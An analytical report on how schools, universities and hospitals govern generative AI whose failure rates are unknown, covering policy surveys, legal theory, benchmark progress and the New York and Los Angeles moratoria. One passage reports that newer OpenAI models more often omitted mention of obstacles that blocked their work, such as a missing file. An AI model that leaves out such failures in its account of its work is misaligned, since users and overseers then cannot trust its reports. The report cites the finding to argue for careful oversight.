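# School, University and Hospital Rules for Generative AI, and What They Show About Governing Tools Whose Failures Are Unknown

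## The problem of writing rules for a tool whose failures are unknown

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to instructions. It reached a wide public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Schools, universities and hospitals have been writing rules for it ever since, starting with the school bans of 2022 and 2023. Most of these rules are acceptable-use policies, which are an institution's published rules on who may use a tool, for what, and under which conditions. School districts had already written such policies for the internet, and New York City keeps its Internet Acceptable Use and Safety Policy beside its newer rules on AI.

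People writing an AI policy face capability uncertainty, which means that when they write a rule, they don't know what the tool can do now or what its next version will do. A hospital that buys an infusion pump gets a device with a fixed purpose and a record of how such pumps break down, but a chatbot has no fixed purpose. The same product can draft a discharge letter, mark an essay and answer a question about the French Revolution, and its maker may replace the underlying model several times in a school year.

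### Who writes the policy, and what force it has

A school district issues its policy through an administrative hierarchy. New York City Public Schools, the largest school system in the United States, issued its AI policy for the 2026–27 school year with a note from its chancellor, after public consultation in the spring. The policy binds the district's schools and staff, as well as community organisations that teach in its buildings during school hours. Teachers must follow it as an instruction from their employer, and students can be disciplined for breaking it. The policy is subject to law. If a disabled student's education plan calls for assistive technology, the district must provide it regardless of the AI policy, and a state statute requires every vendor to sign an agreement on how it will handle student data. The chancellor has no comparable authority over what students do on their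 phones at home.

Universities divide this authority. Typically, a faculty senate or provost's office writes the academic-integrity code, while each instructor decides in the syllabus how much students may use software for help in that course. Two sections of the same course can therefore have opposite rules. The code binds students because a conduct panel can fail or suspend them under it, usually after a hearing. A central office has less leverage over professors, and much of what it publishes for them is advice.

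A hospital can enforce its policy through contracts. UW Medicine's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Healthcare Setting* (2025), signed by the health system's chief compliance officer, covers every actual or proposed use of AI in clinical care or business operations. If a use needs internal review, nobody may sign the vendor's contract until the use has been reviewed and approved. A vendor that handles patient records on the hospital's behalf must also sign a separate agreement under federal privacy law. The policy does not cover education, so a medical student at the University of Washington can be subject to the compliance office's rules on the ward and an instructor's rules in class.

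### Why an average error rate is not enough

A tool's failure distribution is how often it fails, in which cases, and how badly. An average error rate is often a poor summary of it. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two tools for drafting documents, and each makes errors in 2% of drafts. Tool A's errors are trivial slips of wording that occur at random, while tool B's are all in drug doses for children. If 2% of the drafts are for children's doses, tool B gets every one of them wrong.

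A little notation shows what the average leaves out. Sort the cases into types, and let $p_i$ be the share of cases of type $i$, $e_i$ the chance of an error in a case of that type, and $h_i$ the harm that one such error does. Then

$$\text{average error rate}=\sum_i p_i e_i, \qquad \text{expected harm per case}=\sum_i p_i e_i h_i.$$

Both tools have an average error rate of 0.02, but if a slip of wording counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong dose for a child as 1,000, the expected harm per case is 0.02 units with tool A and 20 with tool B. A manager who compares only error rates cannot tell the tools apart, and one who tests tool B only on an adult ward will find no errors.

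An institution writing a policy usually lacks three things. The first is the tool's present failure rate, and even that is hard to learn, since bounding a low rate takes hundreds of trials without a failure. UW Medicine sensibly treats a proposed use as a possible elevated risk if the system's error rate is unknown, just as it does if the rate is higher than current standard practice. New York City Public Schools reviews each tool for data privacy and security before students use it, but the district acknowledges that it has yet to build the capacity to evaluate bias or instructional effectiveness, so a tool can pass the review without anyone in the district having measured how often it is wrong.

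The institution also doesn't know where the failures cluster, meaning the individual values of $e_i$. An average doesn't reveal them, so somebody has to guess which types of case matter and test those separately. A figure from another hospital with a different mix of patients may mislead. UW Medicine's error-rate test alone would treat tools A and B the same, but its other grounds for review, such as any effect on clinical care, would bring tool B's doses to a reviewer's attention.

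It also doesn't know how either will change with the next version. A new model can change every $e_i$ at once and make some of them worse. The shares $p_i$ change too, because staff who see a tool improve start to trust it with harder work.

### Eight months on one benchmark

The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 helps measure how fast AI systems can change between versions. An AI system plays unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the goal and rules as it goes. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve all of the games, while frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, scored below 1% as of March 2026.

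| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

All the models named in the table are OpenAI's. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes that score to the adapted setup. The 70.3% figure comes from ARC Prize's announcement, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

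These percentages measure how efficiently a model acts compared with a human baseline, not how often it succeeds at the work of a school or hospital. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize cautions that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and a pharmacist could not use a score of 100% to judge whether a model gets doses right. Such a score does show that "models can't do this" can be fair in spring and false by autumn, and a policy that relies on such a statement has no means of detecting the change. UW Medicine expects its policy to evolve with the technology, but the policy's next listed review date is September 2028, three years after it took effect.

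Specialists also failed to predict the change. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff expected AI to remain less efficient than humans, so that even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. By September, GPT-6 Astra on the adapted setup was using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. If a test's designers can misjudge AI progress on it that badly within six months, a district's technology office has little chance of predicting better.

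The July episode also shows that a model's present failure rate depends on its settings. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with the official setup and got 13.3%. Its researchers then switched on two settings that the company already used in its own products, one to retain the model's reasoning and one to condense its history, and the same model scored 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the comparison is still a useful warning that a hospital testing a model in a chat window may learn little about how the same model performs inside its records system.

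Newer versions can also fail in new ways. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced these omissions. One commentator, Mowshowitz, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted. A clinic could be worse off with the newer models, because a reader will spot a clumsy sentence in a patient summary much sooner than a laboratory result left out without comment.

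### Rules, standards and the price of being specific

An institution that knows little about how a tool will fail still has to decide how specific its policy should be. Legal theorists usually frame this as a choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when the law gets its content, which for a rule is before anyone acts and for a standard is afterwards, from whoever judges the act. UW Medicine's policy contains both. It requires review if a use involves 2,000 or more users, which is a rule that anyone can check in advance. It also lets staff use ChatGPT to develop content without review if they enter none of the hospital's data and the result is "carefully vetted for Accuracy". That last condition is a standard, because what counts as careful becomes clear only when something has gone wrong and a supervisor has to decide.

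Kaplow's argument is about cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to settle the content in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, because each person must work out what they require and each adjudicator must do so again. People are also more likely to behave as a rule's authors intended when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. An inequality captures the trade. Write $C_R$ and $C_S$ for the cost of creating a rule and a standard, $c_R$ and $c_S$ for the cost of applying each to one decision, and $n$ for the number of decisions. The rule is cheaper overall when

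$$n > \frac{C_R - C_S}{c_S - c_R}.$$

Suppose a rule on AI feedback for essays takes 300 more hours of investigation than a vague standard would, but saves teachers six minutes per decision. The time saved equals the extra investigation time after 3,000 decisions. A large district would make that many within days, but a small college department may never make that many.

With generative AI, $n$ counts only the decisions people make before the rule goes out of date. If a new version changes where the tool fails, the institution must pay to investigate again and the count restarts. On cost alone, then, rapid changes in capability are a reason to prefer standards.

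I think cost alone is a bad guide here, though, because a standard moves the ignorance instead of removing it.

 

A nurse told to check an AI-generated draft carefully knows no better than the compliance office which lines to distrust, and has less time to find out. Institutions also enforce a standard like this by judging conduct afterwards, which works better for a disputed essay than for a wrong injection, when the patient may already have been harmed.

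### Collingridge's dilemma

The timing of control raises a related problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in 1980 in a passage that Genus and Stirling reproduce in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the early lack of knowledge to two causes: young technologies are still changing, and their effects show only after people deploy them at scale and build them into social and economic life.

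A school or hospital can most easily reject a tool before it signs a contract, trains its staff and rearranges its work around the tool. UW Medicine bans signing contracts before review, so it decides while it can still refuse the tool but has the least experience with it.

Generative AI makes Collingridge's dilemma worse in one respect. In his account, waiting at least brings knowledge of the technology. But experience with one version of a chatbot is only a partial guide to the next, while dependence on it carries over in full, because lesson plans still assume it and the department has already reorganised its paperwork. An institution can therefore come to depend on a chatbot while knowing little about how the current version fails.

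Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct later. Genus and Stirling object that many who cite the dilemma reduce this to watching for errors. Collingridge also wanted to keep several technical options open, to choose technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and to manage entrenchment as it develops. New York's high-school programme partly fits this approach. The district has kept its options open by approving five pilots with different tools, and each student may take part in only one, so dropping a tool would disturb relatively few classrooms. But the district is still developing its plan for evaluating the pilots, so it is less certain how much it will learn from them.

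### How the harms differ

How easily a harm can be corrected depends on the kind of harm, and this differs between institutions. Schools typically worry about lost learning. New York City Public Schools warns that generative AI can make it easier for students to bypass thinking they need to do themselves. This is hard to notice at the time because the homework still comes in, possibly better than before. The weakness may surface a year or more later, in a course that assumes the skill. By then it is hard to tell whether a chatbot, a weak teacher or a bad year caused it, particularly if the whole class was using a chatbot.

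A wrong grade at a university is easier to correct. The student sees it, has a motive to complain and can ask a human examiner to reread the work. Appeals take time and some students never file one, but an appeal can undo most of the harm. It is reasonable to tolerate a vague standard where a second reader can correct the result.

A wrong dose can cause harm within hours that may not be reversible, and finding out later that the reviewer was careless doesn't help the patient. Hospitals therefore have the strongest reason to decide what a rule says in advance, including for uses whose failure rate nobody has measured. Schools, by contrast, can usually survive any single bad answer from a chatbot, but feedback is so slow that a mistaken policy can run for years before anyone has grounds to change it.

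However, the type of institution is only a rough guide to how much harm a mistake can do. UW Medicine lets staff use ChatGPT to summarise a published paper for their own reading without any review, since a poor summary does little harm. New York's schools reserve counselling and crisis intervention for qualified staff, because a wrong answer in those conversations could do damage that an appeal would not undo.

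## What the published policies say

Most of what is known about the content of AI policies comes from universities, which usually publish theirs online. Researchers have coded hundreds of university policies since 2023, but they have done less work on school district policies and very little on hospital policies.

### Two readings of British university policies

Illingworth (2026), in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, looked for the AI policies of all 163 UK institutions with the power to award degrees. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, published the study in May. Illingworth searched on 16 February 2026 for what a student or parent could find without logging in, and found policies for 96 institutions (59%). For 39 others, the web addresses no longer led to an AI policy, and for the remaining 28 the search found nothing. Some of those 67 probably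 keep a policy behind a login, so 59% is a minimum for the share that have one. The share with a public policy was 75% in the research-intensive Russell Group and 18% among specialist institutions such as conservatoires.

Illingworth first counted words. One list held 34 terms associated with detection and surveillance, such as "misconduct" and "penalty". The other held 43 associated with education and support, such as "learning" and "guidance". If a policy contains $D$ matches from the detection list and $E$ from the education list, then

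$$\text{framing ratio}=\frac{D}{D+E},$$

which runs from 0 for purely educational language to 1 for pure detection. The mean was 0.215. On this measure 83 of the 96 policies (86%) were mainly educational, nine were balanced and four were mainly about detection.

Illingworth then read 19 of the policies in full and coded them paragraph by paragraph, noting for instance whether each one separated AI use from misconduct. Illingworth classified only five as genuinely educational, eight as detection-oriented and two as balanced. The other four were labelled "performatively educational" because they used the vocabulary of education for compliance rules.

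The two methods disagree because the ratio measures vocabulary, while the reading is meant to assess what a document is for. The invented sentence "Read the guidance from learning support before your misconduct hearing" has three words from the education list and one from the detection list. It therefore scores 0.25, well within the educational range, although it concerns a disciplinary case. Real policies can show the same mismatch. The University of Southampton's scored 0.081, but after an opening about critical digital literacy, it lists acceptable and unacceptable uses and warns of disciplinary action. Loughborough's scored 0.364, still on the educational side, though its main content is a procedure for recording AI use. Across all 96 policies, "misconduct" was the second most common keyword, appearing 570 times, compared with 690 for "learning".

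### How much 19 policies can show

Illingworth chose the 19 for variety, so five out of 19 is not an estimate for the sector, and the study doesn't present it as one. But after reading them closely, Illingworth judged that 12 policies the keywords had classed as educational were mainly about compliance. Even if all the unchecked labels were correct, this would lower the educational share from 86% to 74%. Checking the rest could lower it further, but by how much is unknown.

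The verdicts also come from one reader, who had helped develop the principles behind the coding scheme. An Australian study suggests that a second reader might often disagree. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Poudyal (2026) applied 15 invented cases of student AI use to the policies of 20 universities, as they stood in July 2026, and classified each of the 300 combinations on a scale from clearly permitted to clearly prohibited. A second coder independently classified 75 of them, and the two agreed on 57%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.395, where 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether a policy is educational is a different task from deciding whether it forbids an AI-drafted paragraph, but it is at least as subjective. A second reader could plausibly move several of Illingworth's 19 into another category. The texts and codes are public,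 so the coding can be checked.

A public document may also cover only part of an institution's AI guidance. Illingworth praises Durham University's policy, which is more than 9,000 words long, for explaining its reasoning to students. According to an endnote, the document applies to Durham's partnership with Church of England theological colleges, and the university's other AI guidance is on an internal site.

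### Why university surveys give such different figures

Some of the best-known figures are old. McDonald, Johri and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, collected 141 documents from 116 American research universities in October and November 2023, and classed 63% of the universities as encouraging the use of generative AI. Hedrih's news article *Most top US research universities now encourage generative AI use* (December 2025) presented this finding as current. The definition of encouragement was also generous, since a university could qualify by publishing classroom activities that used AI. Of the 116 universities, 54% also advised staff on how to design assignments that discourage students from using AI.

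Differing definitions also explain why two studies seem to conflict over disclosure. *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (LaFrance, 2026) examined about 400 web pages and documents from the 50 American states' flagship public universities, gathered in January 2025 and updated that August. Fifteen of the universities required students to disclose AI use and 34 recommended it. *Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a disclosure rule at 96 of 101 highly ranked American universities. LaFrance looked at what each university requires, while Mehreen and colleagues counted a rule if it appeared anywhere in a university's documents. Much of that material is advice or model wording for instructors to paste into a syllabus. One of their examples, "Students must obtain permission from me", is clearly written in an instructor's voice.

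Counting this way also means that a university can be counted as having opposite rules. Mehreen and colleagues found passages telling students not to generate content with AI at 91 universities, and passages allowing particular uses at 91, so at least 81 of the 101 must have both. Their figures are good evidence of which ideas circulate on a campus, but they can't show which rule a given student has to follow.

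In the American surveys, all 50 flagships leave the use of AI in coursework to the instructor, and all 101 universities in the larger sample have a passage telling students to check with their instructor. Policies differ more on what applies when the instructor hasn't said anything. *Silent on Code?* (Ho, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 Canadian polytechnics with 14 research universities, using documents retrieved on 1 October 2026. Eight of the polytechnics and four of the universities prohibit AI unless the instructor permits it. Nine of the universities leave the decision to the instructor and state no default, so students have to guess if their syllabus doesn't mention AI.

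Binding rules often don't mention AI. Only 17 of the 50 flagships name it in their academic-integrity codes, and only eight of the 27 Canadian institutions mention it in a formal policy. In Poudyal's Australian test, the binding documents did not address generative AI in 100 of the 300 combinations, though softer guidance covered 88 of those. None of the 300 was clearly permitted, because some condition nearly always applied. This contrasts with a headline about universities encouraging AI, but Poudyal set a strict threshold and included cases of obvious dishonesty, such as fabricated references.

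University-wide bans are rare. In *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, Ansari (2026) coded 55 documents, nearly half of them British, and found four that prohibit AI by default. About ten of the 55 were publishers' rules for authors, so four in 55 isn't the rate for universities. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports "total prohibition" in 14 of 91 university policies, but its coders could give one policy several labels, and they might well have applied this one to policies that only give instructors the option of a ban.

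The evidence for international comparisons is weaker. Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance*, searched the websites of 110 leading universities in the United States, Japan and China for university-wide guidance issued by November 2024. They found 124 documents from only 64 universities: all 31 American ones, 27 of 37 in Japan and six of 42 in China. None of the documents prohibited generative AI outright. The study describes Chinese policy as highly centralised, partly because less than 20% of the universities there left decisions to instructors, but less than 20% of six universities is one at most. The safer finding is that 36 leading Chinese universities had published no university-wide guidance two years after ChatGPT appeared.

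| Study | Documents | Date | Who coded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and colleagues | 141, from 116 US research universities | October–November 2023 | Researchers, by hand |
| Li and colleagues | 124, from 64 universities in the US, Japan and China | Issued by November 2024 | Researchers, by theme |
| LaFrance | About 400, from 50 US flagships | January and August 2025 | One researcher |
| Illingworth | 96 UK policies, 19 read closely | February 2026 | Keyword count, then one reader |
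| Poudyal | 138, from 20 Australian universities | July 2026 | One researcher with AI help; a second person checked a quarter |
| Ho and colleagues | 87, from 27 Canadian institutions | October 2026 | An AI system under the researchers' direction |
| Mehreen and colleagues | 694, from 101 US universities | Published November 2026 | AI agents, trained on 432 hand-coded examples |
| Ansari | 55, mostly from universities | Published November 2026 | One researcher with AI help |

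Using AI to code policies has made much larger samples possible, and it may be accurate enough. One of Mehreen's colleagues checked 342 of the AI agents' labels and found that 331 were right. The Canadian results are less reliable. On a second pass, the same AI system changed 22 of its graded codes, raising 21 of them, which suggests that the first pass had missed some guidance. The researchers therefore had the system read the main documents of the remaining institutions in full.

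Nearly all of these samples are of prominent universities. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025), a literature review, also notes that studies tend to sample from world rankings or from American research universities. Policies are less common at ordinary colleges than in these samples, where almost every university has one. LaFrance cites a 2025 survey by EDUCAUSE, an American association for university technology, in which 39% of respondents said their institution had an acceptable-use policy covering AI, up from 23% a year earlier.

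Mehreen and colleagues sorted everything they found into nine recurring rules, none of which requires anyone to measure how often a tool is wrong. The closest rule, found at 98 of the 101 universities, holds students responsible for any inaccurate, biased or unethical output. Like the nurse told to check an AI-generated draft carefully, these students have to catch the tool's errors themselves.

### Schools

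The share of American school districts with AI guidelines rose from 57% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, according to Coffey's *School IT Officials Worried About AI Adoption, Cybersecurity* (2026). The 2026 figure comes from a survey by the Consortium for School Networking, an association of school technology leaders. The survey drew 607 responses from 44 states between January and March, according to Sogolytics' *A Changing Landscape in Education Technology* (2026), the survey company's own account.

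But in a nationally representative survey of 2,069 teachers in February and March, 82% said they had received no formal guidance on applying AI to their work, as Langreo reported in *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (2026). Both figures could be right, because a technology director may know about a document that a teacher has never seen or that doesn't cover teachers' own work. Britten (2026), in *Study*, coded the public policies of 122 districts and schools in 38 states and found that 65% were written mainly for students and only one mainly for staff. Local figures can also be much lower than the national one. In Washington, D.C., 45% of school districts and charter organisations had written rules or guidance for staff and 34% had them for students, according to *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026), a report by OSSE, the city's education agency.

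Britten placed each policy on a five-level scale. The largest group, 44.3%, lets students use AI only when a teacher has authorised it. Another 27.9% have a formal framework that defines approved uses, and 3.3% actively promote AI. A further 17.2% restrict it tightly, and 7.4% prohibit it. These last two groups total 24.6%, but the article gives the restrictive share as "nearly 30%" in one place and "nearly 25%" in another. The sample isn't random, so its averages for single states, such as the one that rates Texas as completely prohibitive, are weak evidence.

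State law increasingly requires school districts to have an AI policy. Langreo counted at least seven states that oblige districts to write one, while 36 education departments, including Puerto Rico's, had issued guidance. Ohio required every public district to adopt a policy by 1 July 2026. Districts that don't want to draft their own can use the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools*. Some states mainly require that a policy exist. Tennessee, for example, requires districts to adopt one and report it to the state, along with how they enforce it. Arkansas goes further and requires an authorised human employee to make any final decision, according to the Education Commission of the States' *State Artificial Intelligence AI Guidelines* (2026).

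Oklahoma's new law is the most detailed in the *Legislative Tracker* (2026) compiled by FutureEd, an education think tank. Before the 2027–28 school year, every district must adopt a policy that covers approved and prohibited uses, data protection, what families are told, and periodic review. The law bars using AI as the primary basis for grading, discipline or placement, and it lets parents withdraw their children from AI tools without an academic penalty.

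It is unclear whether mandates improve policies. In Britten's sample, 63% of districts and schools were in states with official guidance, but only 15.6% mentioned it in their own documents.

### Hospitals

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for hospitals. The closest match in the medical literature, *Investigating the use of generative AI policies among ASPPH member schools*, analyses 18 university policies that apply to schools and programmes of public health, and most of those are about academic integrity. The discussion below therefore relies on three American documents: UW Medicine's policy, a policy from Nebraska and a template from Kansas. They show what a hospital policy may contain, but not how common any provision is.

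The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) shares its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026) with the health system Nebraska Medicine. The policy took effect in June and applies to every AI system that UNMC builds, buys or uses. It bans staff from entering patient information into public or unapproved tools. Staff must review AI output before acting on it, and AI may not make the final decision in place of a clinician or manager. UNMC keeps an inventory of its AI systems and must re-evaluate them periodically in case their performance has deteriorated. Patients can ask for a human to review a decision that AI influenced.

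The Kansas Health Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, published *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* in August 2026, with funding from the nonprofit arm of the state's hospital association. A hospital selects the provisions it wants from 19 core sections, then adds modules for particular tools, such as those that draft clinical notes. Uses that need specific approval include diagnosis or prescribing without a physician's review, and automated triage without real-time clinical oversight. The template is evidence of what the institute thinks a hospital should consider, and some hospitals may leave out many of its provisions.

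The documents differ on what to tell patients. The template requires telling patients aloud before switching on a tool that drafts notes from the conversation, and letting them decline. Nebraska doesn't require disclosure for such notes if a clinician reviews, edits and approves them.

### Comparing the instruments

The table shows the main instruments for each of the three types of institution. The university and school columns include researchers' counts where they exist, while the hospital column covers only the three documents above.

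| Instrument | Universities | School districts | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Rarely university-wide; instructors may ban AI in a course | 7.4% of 122 districts and schools | Bans on particular uses, such as patient data in public tools |
| Disclosure | Required at 15 of 50 flagships, recommended at 34 | Students typically credit AI where a teacher allows it | To patients, mainly when AI output reaches them directly |
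| Human review | Students answer for errors at 98 of 101 universities | Some state laws keep final or high-stakes decisions with staff | Staff must check output before acting on it |
| Approval before use | From the instructor, for the student's use; 46 of 50 flagships also guide staff and students to approved tools | Usually from the teacher | From the institution, for the tool or its use |
| Checks on compliance | Penalties mentioned at 87 of 101 universities | Penalties prominent in the most restrictive quarter | Monitoring of tools, incident reports, staff discipline |
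| Revision | About 60% of 31 leading US universities treat their policies as adaptable | Periodic review required in Oklahoma | Scheduled or periodic review |

Universities and schools mostly regulate students' conduct. Hospitals regulate staff conduct too, but they put much more effort into overseeing the tool itself, which they review, record in a register and monitor afterwards.

### Why the policies differ

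Privacy law doesn't explain this difference well, because it applies to both universities and hospitals. Separate federal statutes require American universities to protect student records and hospitals to protect patient records, so their data rules look alike. Ninety-two of Mehreen's 101 universities warn against giving confidential information to AI systems, which is similar to Nebraska's ban. Privacy law probably does explain why universities, though relaxed about coursework, have central offices that publish lists of approved tools.

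Who is harmed better explains why school and hospital rules differ. A student who lets a chatbot write an essay mainly damages their own education, though classmates may suffer from unfair grading. A patient can be harmed by an error in a tool that somebody else chose. If this difference matters, we would expect schools to write hospital-like rules where AI is used on students rather than by them, and some do. Oklahoma and Arkansas both require a person to make the decision in such cases. LaFrance notes that the University of California, Berkeley, requires extra consultation for "highly consequential automated decision making", although it lets instructors decide how AI is used in class.

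Fear of liability is harder to distinguish from concern about harm, since the injuries that hurt patients most are also the ones they sue over. Schools offer a partial test. Britten reports that most of the districts she worked with this year faced greater risks from staff than from students, such as when employees shared copyrighted curriculum materials or identifiable records of children's special needs. A district worried chiefly about lawsuits would write rules for its staff first. Most have written rules for students, which is evidence against fear of liability being the main motive, at least in schools.

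Professional licensing affects who has to sign off on AI-drafted work. Under the Kansas template, a physician or another advanced clinician must attest to AI-drafted notes, and a hospital can send violations by clinical staff to peer review. Students have no licence, so a university relies on its conduct code instead. Licensing can't explain how much freedom instructors get, because professors generally don't need a licence to teach. All 50 flagship universities trust them to set the rules, which looks more like academic freedom than professional regulation.

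Institutions added their AI policies to different rulebooks. Nebraska's chief information security officer signed its policy, which cites federal cybersecurity standards and leaves clinical validation to the existing clinical committees. British universities often put the policy in their misconduct rules. Of the seven policies that Illingworth found in misconduct rules, six were detection-oriented, compared with two of the other 12. That is a large gap even for so few documents, but the comparison is partly circular, because the coding scheme included a category for institutional framing and Illingworth treated a policy's place in the misconduct rules as one sign that its educational language was superficial.

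Illingworth also argues that the rulebook shaped the policy, not the reverse, because the misconduct rules came first in every case. That order doesn't settle the question, because universities also had teaching offices before ChatGPT, and somebody chose which office would write the policy. A university that already saw AI mainly as a way to cheat would naturally have given the job to the people who deal with cheating.

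The existing rulebook and the distribution of harm probably both shape the policies, and the flagship universities offer the best evidence for the rulebook's influence. At 42 of the 50, an information-technology department or similar office publishes its own AI guidance, and its central rules cover data and approved tools, as hospital rules do. Academic staff at the same universities write rules about permission and honesty. The two groups may be regulating the same chatbot, with the same unknown failures, but each has regulated the part of the problem it already knew how to handle.

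## Bans and temporary moratoria

A school can ban a tool without knowing how often it fails, so a ban is attractive when nobody has measured the failure rate. A moratorium is a ban with a stated end date or point of reconsideration. Few published policies contain an outright ban, but on 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, each announced a moratorium on student use of generative AI. Both had previously blocked ChatGPT and begun to ease the block within a year.

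### New York City from 2023 to 2026

*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in December 2022, and that New York did the same in January 2023. New York was mainly worried about cheating, and it put the chatbot on a list of restricted websites that also included Netflix and Roblox. David Banks, then the schools chancellor, reversed the policy on 18 May 2023. *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023) reports that Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had made the district overlook what AI could do for students and teachers. Banks's team had seen teachers at a Queens middle school use ChatGPT to plan lessons, debate the ethics of AI and research how accurate its answers were.

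That is weak evidence for a decision affecting a district of about 900,000 students, but the case for the block had been no stronger. In Klein's account, neither decision was based on measurements of how often ChatGPT was wrong or how it affected learning.

The city then went almost three years without a firm policy. Many schools wrote their own, and others avoided the subject. On 24 March 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) released draft guidance that sorted uses of AI like a traffic light. Staff could use it for brainstorming, scheduling and first drafts of non-sensitive messages, but not for grading, counselling, monitoring behaviour or writing special-education plans. Student use got a yellow light, meaning that educators should be cautious in deciding when and how to allow it. Gould (2026) notes in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that critics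 found this vague. The yellow light was a standard in Kaplow's sense, and each teacher had to work out what it required.

By the 8 May deadline for public comment, the district had received more than 6,000 comments, 48% from educators and 42% from parents, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). A petition for a two-year moratorium had over 3,000 signatures. On 26 May the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that "we missed the mark". In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter criticising the guidance, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). The district postponed the final guidance, and in July Samuels asked principals to stop buying software until that guidance was ready.

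Only part of the March draft was withdrawn, although people often describe all of it as withdrawn. In September, Samuels said that the guidance for teachers had not changed since March. The protest had led mostly to changes in the rules for students.

### The moratorium and the pilots

The new policy bans software with generative AI that students interact with directly, from 2-K (the city's programme for two-year-olds) to eighth grade. This ban lasts for the 2026–27 school year and covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the system, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The policy also bans companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in every grade.

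The exemptions cover assistive technology for students with disabilities and tools that English learners need, such as a district app that translates between students and teachers. Some accounts of the policy also list e-books, coding, robotics and computer-based tests, but in the district's own text those are exceptions to the new screen-time limits, which took effect alongside the moratorium.

High schools have more freedom. Every student must complete two 45-minute lessons on AI each year, and students in career programmes may use AI tools that the work requires, under a teacher's supervision. The district has also approved five pilots, for at most 50,000 students and five classes per school. That is about 5% of all the city's students, or 17% of those in high school. New York City Public Schools lists an expected weekly "dosage" for each:

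| Pilot | What students do | Expected use per week |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and writing with evidence | 15 minutes |
| Edia | Maths practice with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes, in class only |
| Brisk Teaching | Guided practice on texts or videos the teacher picks | 20–40 minutes |
| Playlab | Work with apps built for an assignment, and check AI output for bias | 45 minutes, with two assignments a term |
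| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects on community problems | One class period |

The Brisk figures are not quite consistent. The district also describes one or two sessions of 10–15 minutes, at most 30 minutes in total, while the Mayor's Office gives 10–20 minutes once or twice a week. An evaluator would need to know which figures are correct.

A new Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators, union representatives, officials and outside experts must deliver policy recommendations in April 2027. Mayor Zohran Mamdani was asked why the moratorium would last one year when advocates wanted two. He answered that the city would extend or amend it depending on the results, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). He did not say what results would lead the city to extend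 or amend it.

### Los Angeles and the London School of Economics

Los Angeles went further on the same day and blocked generative AI on district laptops and tablets for an estimated 378,000 students in all grades, Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson in digital citizenship. The announcement came at the first meeting of a school-board committee set up to recommend an AI policy and surprised board members in the room. The committee will meet until April 2027.

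It isn't clear whether the Los Angeles block will end automatically. The district told K-12 Dive that it applies to the 2026–27 school year, but officials told the board that it holds "until further notice", according to a *Los Angeles Times* report excerpted in Syracuse University's *Jing Lei Discusses AI Ban with Los Angeles Times* (2026). The committee also has a harder job than New York's coalition. The district has announced no pilots, so the committee will have to rely on other districts' evidence or on whatever Los Angeles recorded before September.

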